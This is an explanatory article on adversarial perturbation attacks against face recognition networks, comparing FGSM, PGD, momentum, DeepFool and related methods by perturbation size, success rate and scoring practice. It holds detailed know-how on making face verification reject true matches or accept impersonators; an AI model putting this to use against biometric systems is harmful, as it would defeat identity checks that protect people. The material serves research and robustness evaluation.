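# Perturbation attacks on face recognition networks: DeepFool, gradient methods and Elastic-Net compared by size, success and visibility

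## How face recognition networks decide, and how an attack on them is measured

Face recognition networks are neural networks that turn a picture of a face into numbers, which a computer uses to judge whose face it is. Phones use them to unlock, payment services to approve transactions and border agencies to check travellers. Like other image networks, they can be fooled by slight, calculated changes to an image's pixels. Such changes can make the system miss a true match or accept a false one, while a person still sees much the same face. The perturbation, written δ, is the altered image minus the original. Szegedy and colleagues first computed such perturbations in 2013, against networks that sort images into classes, as Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) recount in their survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*.

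Researchers have since developed many ways to compute δ. Gradient methods change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. DeepFool steps towards the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The Elastic-Net attack, which extends an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a perturbation that is small by two measures at once. Published comparisons differ on which method is best, partly because experimenters attacked different kinds of recognition system and defined success differently.

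### From photograph to decision

In a deployed system, a detector normally finds the face in a photograph and locates five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture to put the landmarks at standard positions, and crops it before passing it to the network. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used method of training face networks, crops each face to 112 by 112 pixels. Its network converts the crop into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of one person's pictures closer together and those of different people further apart.

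To compare two faces, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the similarity reaches a threshold τ, the system accepts the pair as the same person.

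Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, built such a system from public components and set τ at about 0.227. For simplicity, suppose an embedding had three numbers instead of 512, and two photographs gave a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (2, −2, 1). Both vectors have length 3, and a · b = 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44, and the system accepts the pair. If a perturbation of the first photograph moves its embedding to (2, 2, 1), the dot product drops to 1 and the similarity to 0.11, so the system rejects the pair. The attacker only had to lower the similarity below 0.227 and did not need to make the face resemble anyone else's.

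Some papers use squared distance instead of cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so it runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) gives 1.1 as an example threshold, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.45. The best threshold varies between networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, computed it for 15 networks and found squared distances from 1.083 to 1.683, or cosines from 0.46 down to 0.16. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore a match on some of these networks and a mismatch on others.

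The choice of threshold also trades off two kinds of error. Raising τ lowers the false-accept rate, the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, but makes the system reject more same-person pairs. Mahmoudifar chose the threshold at which the two error rates were equal, 8.3% on his test pairs. Attack papers more often fix the false-accept rate at 1%. The face verification test run by NIST, the US standards institute, has a far stricter default of one false match in a million, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026.

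### Networks with class scores and networks without

Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, and identification means deciding which person on a list an image shows. A network can do identification as a plain classifier. Its last layer produces one score for each person on the list, and the network picks the person with the highest score, so it can name only people on the list.

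Deng and colleagues train their network this way, on data sets of up to tens of thousands of people, then discard the scoring layer and keep the embedding. Schroff and colleagues skip the scoring layer and train the embedding directly, on triplets of two pictures of one person and one picture of somebody else. Either way, the trained network can handle people it was not trained on, because the system only has to store an embedding for each new person. The system can also do identification by searching its stored embeddings for the closest one, so a paper may use the word "identification" whether or not its network had class scores.

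A classifier's answer changes wherever another person's score overtakes the right one, so a face may have thousands of boundaries around it, and an attacker can tell from the scores which are close. An embedding network used for verification has a single boundary, the set of images whose similarity to the other photograph equals τ, and that boundary moves when the other photograph changes. Attacks written in terms of class scores therefore need a new objective for verification. Yang and colleagues had to supply one for the Carlini-Wagner attack before running it on faces.

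### What the attacker wants and knows

Dodging, sometimes called evasion or obfuscation, means making the system miss a true match. Impersonation means making it accept a false one. In the terms of the wider literature, Vakhshiteh and colleagues class impersonation as a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong answer, and dodging as an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. They consider untargeted attacks easier because there are more ways to succeed. This is clear for a classifier with 1,000 names, where any of the 999 wrong names counts as a success.

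The argument is weak for verification, where dodging and impersonation cross the same threshold in opposite directions. Mahmoudifar used the same gradient attack and budget for both, and impersonation succeeded on 82.5% of different-person pairs, while dodging succeeded on only 49.5% of same-person pairs. His lenient threshold probably accounts for some of this gap, because a system that already accepts 8% of different-person pairs leaves many others just below the threshold. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

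An attack's measured success depends on the threshold and on how the photographs are cropped. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen published methods for protecting photographs from recognition. Ten of them used the same four thresholds, which first appeared in 2021. On uncropped photographs, those thresholds accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of different-person pairs, against a nominal 1%. When one of the impersonation methods was rerun with a corrected threshold, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, with no change to the images. The paper also tested dodging perturbations computed with a standard gradient attack. Scored on whole, shrunken photographs, as in many of the papers, 54.8% succeeded. After proper face detection, alignment and cropping, the success rate for the same files was 24.4%.

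Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change with each pixel value. A black-box attacker, who cannot do this, may instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a network the attacker can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. Parlayıcı and colleagues, for example, computed each perturbation on three networks and tested it on a fourth.

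Printed glasses, hats and patches are a different kind of attack because they put a visible object in front of the camera instead of making small changes across a digital image. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) therefore classes eyeglasses and masks as spoofs.

### The size of a perturbation

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Here each runs from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is a list of 37,632 changes, and there are three usual ways to reduce it to one number:

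- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squares, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

One perturbation might change every value by 8/255, a common limit in attack papers, while another changes only 1,000 values, under 3% of the total, by 0.2 each.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37,632 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 6.1 | 1,181 |
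| 1,000 values by 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 200 |

Which of the two perturbations is smaller depends on the norm. They are nearly the same size in L2, but the sparse one is more than six times larger in L∞ and about six times smaller in L1.

Papers also report perturbation sizes on different pixel scales. Many use the 0 to 255 range of ordinary image files. All three norms grow in proportion to the pixel values, so dividing by 255 converts any of them to the 0 to 1 scale. An L∞ of 8 becomes 0.031, and an L2 of 1,552 becomes 6.1. Mahmoudifar's pixels run from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the 0 to 1 range, so halving his sizes converts them. His largest budget, printed as 0.010, is 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.3/255.

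Yang and colleagues calculate L2 differently. They keep the 0 to 255 scale and divide by the square root of the number of values, which gives a typical change per value. Converting this to a plain L2 for a 112 by 112 crop requires multiplying by √37,632, about 194, and dividing by 255. For dodging on their ArcFace network, the median smallest perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack found was 0.79 in their units, or a plain L2 of 0.60, roughly a tenth of the L2 sizes in the table.

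Their division accounts for the size of the crop, which affects plain L2 and L1 and differs between face networks. On a crop of 160 by 160 pixels, the size Mahmoudifar used, changing every value by 8/255 still gives an L∞ of 0.031, but L2 rises to 8.7 and L1 to 2,409.

### Two ways of keeping score

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attack software, divide gradient-based attacks into two families by the problem they solve. A fixed-budget attack receives a limit ε, the budget, and does as much damage as it can inside it:

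maximise the system's error on x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack has no such limit and looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the system being wrong about x + δ

FGSM and PGD, two gradient methods, belong to the fixed-budget family. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Elastic-Net are minimum-norm attacks.

Experimenters score a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at ε, which means little without the value of ε and the set of pairs counted. In one test by Parlayıcı and colleagues, a transferred gradient attack dodged recognition 3.2% of the time at 8/255, 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. Experimenters also differ in which pairs they count. Mahmoudifar attacked 400 pairs, all of which his system had judged correctly beforehand. Yang and colleagues average over all test pairs, so a pair that the network got wrong even without an attack counts as a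 success. This adds less than two percentage points on their networks, which are at least 98.2% accurate, but it would have added about eight points on Mahmoudifar's system.

The choice of comparison photograph can matter more than either. Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly measure dodging against the unaltered version of the same photograph, so the similarity starts at 1 and has to fall a long way. Mahmoudifar compares two different photographs of a person, which are less alike to begin with. His white-box attack dodged 49.5% of the time at only 1.3/255. White-box access surely explains some of the gap between that result and 3.2% at 8/255, but the two attacks also had to lower the similarity by different amounts.

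Researchers usually score minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbations found. Cinà and colleagues point out that the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. The median is therefore one point on the curve of success rate against budget. A success rate measured at a fixed budget, as the share of images on which the attack succeeds, is usually a different point on that curve.

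Median perturbation size and success rate at a fixed budget can rank two attacks differently. Suppose that on five face images attack P finds perturbations with L∞ sizes of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 (in units of 1/255), and attack Q finds sizes of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. P's median is 3 and Q's is 6, so P looks twice as good. But at a budget of 8, Q succeeds on all five images and P on only three. If a paper reported only "median 3/255" for P and "100% at 8/255" for Q, both figures would be correct, but readers couldn't use them to rank the attacks.

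Curves measured on real networks also cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify everyday objects and ranked the networks by how well they withstood attack. In one test, changing ε from its usual value moved 17 of the defended networks at least five places in the ranking.

The remedy is to plot, for every ε, the share of images on which the attack succeeds with a perturbation no larger than ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so the curve can be drawn by counting how many of these fall within each ε. For a fixed-budget attack, Yang and colleagues repeat the attack on each pair at different budgets to find the smallest ε that works. Both kinds of attack can then be compared on one graph, provided that the norm, the images and the network are the same.

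A fair comparison also requires giving each attack the same amount of computation. The size of the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest possible size, and a longer search may lower it. Cinà and colleagues therefore cap the number of forward and backward passes each attack may make through the network. They count passes rather than iterations because some attacks make several passes per iteration.

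## Gradient methods: FGSM and its iterated forms

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a perturbation with one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a faster alternative to the optimisation used in Szegedy's earlier experiments. Its iterated forms, BIM and PGD, repeat this calculation with smaller steps.

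### One step along the sign of the gradient

The attacker needs a loss J, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. For a classifier, J is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right person. FGSM works with any loss that has a gradient, including a verification system's similarity score. This answers Kilany and Mahfouz's objection that FGSM relies on class probabilities, which verification systems lack. Mahmoudifar lowered the similarity of same-person pairs and raised that of different-person pairs, changing only the first photograph in each pair.

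The gradient g has one entry for each pixel value, the slope of J as that value increases. If the changes are small, the slopes predict the new loss:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is the first-order, or linear, expansion of the loss. With an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

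δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. A pixel value with a steep slope and one with almost none both move by ε, because a small gain costs nothing extra in L∞.

As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, these small gains add up. If the average slope has size m, the loss rises by εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values n. Random noise of the same size is far less effective, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all slopes have the same size and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the typical effect is only εm√n. For a face crop with 37,632 values, FGSM's predicted effect is about 194 times larger (√37,632).

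FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their neural network, trained to classify all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images under attack. An ε of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual 8/255, but people can still read the digits because the original images are almost purely black and white.

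Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test of this explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and their slopes change at the borders between regions. If the explanation is right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. In the test, they lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more borders than random directions did. FGSM can still succeed because the loss may keep rising from one region to the next, but a linear estimate of that rise may be badly wrong.

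### The L1 and L2 versions

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, the paper that introduced the Elastic-Net attack, give two more fast gradient steps, one for each of the other norms:

L2: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

L1: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₁

Both versions have a minus sign because they lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. They move each pixel value in proportion to its slope. If an image had only three pixel values, with slopes of 6, −3 and 2, the gradient's L1 norm would be 11 and its L2 norm would be 7.

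| Budget | Step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.03 | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | 0.33 |
| L2, ε = 0.07 | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.49 |
| L1, ε = 0.11 | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.49 |

The L1 and L2 steps are identical here. The two formulas always give the same direction and differ only in the norm used to measure its length. That direction is the best one for L2 but not for L1, where changing only the first value by the whole 0.11 would raise the predicted loss by 0.66. The best linear step in L1 changes only the value with the steepest gradient, until that value reaches the end of the pixel scale.

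Chen and colleagues use this L1 step and its iterated form as baselines for their Elastic-Net attack. When that attack finds perturbations with a much smaller L1 norm, part of its advantage may come from the weakness of the baselines.

### BIM and PGD, step by step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method, BIM, which many papers call I-FGSM. It works as follows:

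1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, return it to the edge of that range. If it is below 0 or above 1, return it to 0 or 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level on the 0 to 255 scale. They ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounds, with ε in the same units, which gives 10 rounds for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of its allowed range. At ε = 8, a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 250 can end only from 242 to 255 because the scale stops there.

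Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a different starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it at a point chosen uniformly at random within the budget. "Projection" refers to step 4, the return to the nearest allowed image. In L∞, projection clips each value separately, while in L2 it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

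The random start is useful in face recognition when an attacker wants a photograph to stop matching an unaltered copy of itself. The similarity begins at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so BIM has no direction to follow until a small random change makes the gradient nonzero.

It also lets the attacker run PGD several times and keep the best result. On small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps. They then restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations. On networks like those they tested, restarts should therefore matter mainly for images already close to being misclassified.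 *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD, still used several restarts, along with 20 steps and a random start.

Papers define the methods slightly differently. In the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), BIM is L∞ PGD without the random start. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) leaves clipping out of I-FGSM and adds it only for PGD, although Kurakin and colleagues included it from the beginning. The step size, number of steps and starting point therefore describe an attack better than its name.

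### Why many small steps succeed where one large step fails

FGSM uses the slopes of the loss at the original image. If the loss is curved, those slopes change as the pixels change, but FGSM does not recalculate them. For example, suppose that changing one pixel value by s levels and another by t levels changes the loss by 2s + t − st. Suppose also that the network makes an error once the loss has risen by 5, and that the budget is 8 levels per pixel value.

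At the start the slopes are 2 and 1, so FGSM raises both values by the same amount. At the full budget of 8, the linear formula predicts a rise of 24, but the loss actually falls by 40. A smaller budget doesn't help, because the loss never rises by more than 2.25 when both values increase equally. BIM, with steps of one level, does better:

| Steps taken | Change (s, t) | Slopes at that point | Rise in loss |
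|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (2, −2) | 6 |

After the second step, the slope for t has turned negative, so BIM lowers the second value again. The third step raises the loss above 5, and the perturbation is well within the budget.

Large networks behave in much the same way. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 2/255, the smallest value they used, FGSM halved the network's accuracy. Raising ε to 32/255 lowered it almost no further. Accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where the noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did when ε was below 48/255.

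Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that FGSM's problem is the direction of its step rather than its size. For each image they tried 1,000 values of ε, from 0.001 to 1, and counted a success if any value made the network choose a particular wrong class. The one-step L∞ attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on handwritten digits, 52.3% on small object photographs and 3% on ImageNet. The ten-step L∞ attack succeeded every time on all three sets.

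A single step works better when any wrong class counts as success. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four ImageNet networks with this goal. With full access to the network, FGSM succeeded on 55.3% to 72.9% of images, depending on the network, and its iterated form on 98.6% to 100%.

Mądry and colleagues also compared the directions of PGD's perturbations with the original gradient. The perturbations resembled that gradient less as they grew larger, and some pointed partly against it, which FGSM perturbations cannot do at any budget.

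### What momentum adds

A plain iterated attack forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. Dong and colleagues changed this in MI-FGSM, where the MI stands for "momentum iterative". The attack keeps a running total v of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

vₜ₊₁ = μ · vₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ controls how much weight earlier gradients keep, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated method. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents a single large one from dominating the sum, since gradient sizes vary greatly between steps.

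Suppose that, after this division, the slopes for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit. The plain method moves the value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the value moves up four times. Dong and colleagues argue that these steadier updates move the attack past poor local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss even though a better perturbation exists further away.

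Momentum does little to improve attacks on a network that the attacker can inspect. In Dong and colleagues' test on Inception v3, the iterated attack succeeded on every image with or without it. When they tried the altered images on another network, Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Attacks designed to transfer between networks therefore often build on momentum.

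### Spending the budget, or searching for the smallest one

FGSM changes every pixel value where the loss has a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, except values that reach 0 or 1 first. It makes the full change even if a tenth of it would have fooled the network. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has made an error, and its objective does not reward smaller perturbations, so many values end at the edge of their allowed range. The average L∞ size of these perturbations therefore mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of ε and does not measure how easily the network fails.

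Some iterated versions change many pixel values by less than the maximum ε. Dong and colleagues set the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps, so a value changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. The L2 and L1 sizes of the result can then be well below those of an FGSM perturbation with the same ε.

To estimate the smallest perturbation that works, an experimenter can repeat the attack at many budgets, as Chen and colleagues did with a grid of 1,000 values. For the iterated attacks, ten steps at each budget took 10,000 gradient calculations per image, slightly more than the 9,000 they allowed for the Carlini-Wagner and Elastic-Net attacks. The search needs much less computation for one-step attacks, because the gradient at the original image is the same for every budget and the experimenter only has to recheck the network's output.

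A binary search, which halves the remaining range after each trial, would need only about ten trials for the same 1,000 values. It assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, but it can be false for FGSM. In the two-pixel example, the loss rises when both values move by one level and falls when they move by eight. A binary search could therefore miss a small budget that works, while a full grid with fine enough spacing would find it.

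To find a small perturbation, both searches measure size only in the attack's own norm. An L∞ attack does not limit how many pixels change, so even its smallest successful perturbation may be large in L1.

### FGSM and PGD on faces

*Research on The Security of Face Recognition Systems* (Ma, 2025) compared FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.03, or about 7.7/255. Ma attacked an InceptionResnetV1 network trained on VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs. The test images came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and were resized to 160 by 160 pixels. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 42.45% under FGSM and to 21.58% under PGD.

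Ma reports "attack success rates" of 57.55% and 78.42%, calculated as 100 minus the accuracy under attack. These rates therefore include the 2.3% of faces that the system misread before any attack. Among the faces it had read correctly, the rates are 56.6% and 77.9% (the fall in accuracy divided by 97.7%), assuming that the attacks did not correct any of the original mistakes. The difference here is less than one percentage point.

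The details missing from Ma matter more. Ma gives the size of the data set but not the number of images attacked, PGD's step size and number of steps, or what counted as a correct answer. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, 4,069 people in the set appear in only one photograph, so the system cannot have matched every picture to another of the same person. If Ma scored pairs instead, the results may combine dodging and impersonation, whose success rates differed by 33 percentage points in Mahmoudifar's test.

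PGD's success rate also looks low for an attacker with full access to the network. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), a momentum attack that randomly varies its input succeeded every time at 8/255 on MobileFace, the face network used to compute the perturbations. Ma may have run PGD for too few steps or with a poor step size. If so, the true gap between FGSM and PGD at this budget is wider than Ma measured.

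Mahmoudifar's 2026 thesis contains a better-documented comparison on the same type of network, also trained on VGGFace2. He ran both attacks at the same series of budgets and chose the threshold using photographs of people who did not appear in the test. As in Ma's experiment and the tests on digits and objects, PGD did more damage than FGSM at equal ε, although Mahmoudifar's largest budget was only about a sixth of Ma's. The success rates in the two face recognition experiments are not directly comparable, because Ma's scoring is unclear and the experiments used different pixel scales.

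## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that computes the direction and length of each step from the network's scores and their gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed it to measure how easily a network can be fooled.

### The shortest step for a linear model

Suppose a model sorts images into two classes with a linear score, f(x) = w · x + b. It chooses one class when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A step of a given L2 length changes f most when it runs along w, at right angles to the boundary, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

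δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The step δ has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the length is 10/5 = 2 and δ is (−1.2, −1.6). This step lowers f by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, exactly enough to reach the boundary.

A neural network's score is nonlinear, so DeepFool uses the gradient at the current image in place of w. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the score were linear, then recalculates the gradient at the new image. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, extended to many variables.

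In the two-pixel example used earlier for FGSM and BIM, changing the two values by s and t levels raised the loss by 2s + t − st, and the network made an error once the loss had risen by 5. The further rise needed for an error is f = 5 − 2s − t + st.

| Iteration | Change so far (s, t) | f | Gradient of f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 5 | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
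| Stop | (3, 0) | −1 | | |

In the first row, the squared length of the gradient is 5, so the step is −5/5 × (−2, −1) = (2, 1). If f were linear, it would be 0 after this step, but because f is curved, its value is 2. The second step makes f negative, and DeepFool stops with a perturbation of L2 size 3.

BIM reached this same point in three steps, but closer points also work. Changing the first value by 2.5 would reach the boundary, and the nearest boundary point, at about (2.07, −0.80), is 2.22 away. DeepFool's first step raised the second value and its second step undid that, while the smallest perturbation lowers it.

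### Many classes and other norms

With many classes, DeepFool also has to find the nearest boundary. For every other class k, it computes the score gap fₖ (the score of k minus the score of the current class) and the gap's gradient wₖ. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖. The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring person. A gap of size 4 with a gradient of length 1 gives a distance of 4, while a gap of size 6 with a gradient of length 3 gives a distance of only 2.

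The full algorithm is:

1. Start from the original image and note the network's answer.
2. For every other class k, compute fₖ and wₖ at the current image.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖.
4. Move the image by |fₗ| · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖².
5. If the network still gives its original answer, go back to step 2.
6. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

The last step is needed because the image may end on the boundary instead of beyond it. The nearest class can change from one iteration to the next, so the attacker does not choose which person the network will identify. The network should also classify the starting image correctly. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), moving a misclassified image to its nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

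Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They still believe its results are good approximations, because the perturbations are so small.

To minimise another norm Lp, the attack measures the gradient in the matching norm Lq, where q = p/(p − 1). It chooses the class with the smallest |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖q and changes each pixel value i by

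rᵢ = |fₗ| · |wₗ,ᵢ|^(q−1) · sign(wₗ,ᵢ) / (‖wₗ‖q)^q

With p = 2, this is the step above. For L∞, q is 1 and the step becomes |fₗ| · sign(wₗ) / ‖wₗ‖₁, which is an FGSM step with a calculated ε. For a gap of 10 and a gradient of (3, 4), the L∞ step changes both values by 10/7, or about 1.43, while the largest change in the L2 step is 1.6.

Step 2 needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation for a face classifier with thousands of names. The FAB attack, a later method built on the same idea, has the same problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) therefore suggests targeting one wrong class at a time, chosen from the likely ones, when a data set has many classes. For verification, an attacker can use the similarity minus the threshold as f.

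### What follows from stopping at the boundary

DeepFool stops as soon as the network's answer changes, which keeps its perturbations very small. It nearly always succeeds on ordinary networks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) allowed it 100 iterations per image in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. It succeeded on 98.5% of ImageNet photographs and 99.7% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The median L2 sizes of the perturbations were 0.27 and 0.15, respectively. Handwritten digits were an exception, and it succeeded on only 75.4% of them.

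Unlike PGD, however, DeepFool leaves the wrong class barely ahead of the right one. If the image lands exactly on the boundary before the final multiplication, removing 2% of the perturbation is enough to move it back across.

In practice the margin is somewhat larger, because the last step often goes too far, as it did in the two-pixel example. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, shrank DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 and found that the success rate fell sharply at about 90% of full length. The margin is still thin for an attacker, so rounding the pixel values when saving the image may undo the misclassification, and another network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly.

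### The original comparison with FGSM

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the ratios.

| Network | Images | DeepFool size | FGSM size | DeepFool time | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Digits | 20% | 100% | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected | Digits | 11% | 39% | 50 ms | 10 ms |
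| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | 800 ms | 80 ms |

The times are per image, measured on a laptop for the first four networks and on a graphics card for the last two. DeepFool took four to ten times as long as FGSM, but it was more than 30 times faster than the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues on the four networks where both ran. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than that method's. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

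The comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage over FGSM. DeepFool found a separate perturbation size for each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole data set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. Most images therefore received a larger FGSM perturbation than they needed. The table also measures FGSM's perturbations in L2, although FGSM limits their size in L∞. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in L∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in L2.

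Cinà and colleagues later searched for the smallest successful FGSM budget on each image separately. They scored attacks by "optimality", which measures how closely an attack's curve of success against budget matches the curve obtained by taking the best result of any attack on each image, with 100% for identical curves. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended, DeepFool scored 40.6% in L2 and the L2 version of FGSM 37.9%. In L∞, FGSM scored 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. The networks differ from those of 2015, but FGSM's lead in L∞ suggests that much of the original gap came from using a single ε.

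One defended network, which deliberately obscures its gradients, lowers DeepFool's averages. DeepFool fooled it on every image in L2, but with perturbations so large that its optimality was only 0.9%. Excluding this network widens DeepFool's lead in L2 to about 51% against 38%, but FGSM still leads in L∞, with about 66% against 58%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images attacked with DeepFool. On the digit networks, the average perturbation DeepFool needed then rose by about half, which they took as a gain in robustness. But DeepFool's perturbations can also grow because it has become worse at finding the boundary.

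Measurements by Rony and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They attacked an ordinary digit-recognition network and one that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. DeepFool's median perturbation was 2.29 on the ordinary network and 5.29 on the defended one, which suggests that the defended network was 2.3 times as robust. With Rony and colleagues' own stronger attack, the medians were 1.43 and 1.90, a ratio of only 1.3.

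### DDN: adjusting the length after every step

That stronger attack is DDN ("decoupled direction and norm"). In each iteration, it adds a step along the gradient of the loss and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set L2 length. This length grows by 5% if the current image does not yet fool the network and shrinks by 5% if it does. DDN keeps crossing the boundary in both directions, while DeepFool stops at the first crossing. After a fixed number of iterations, DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

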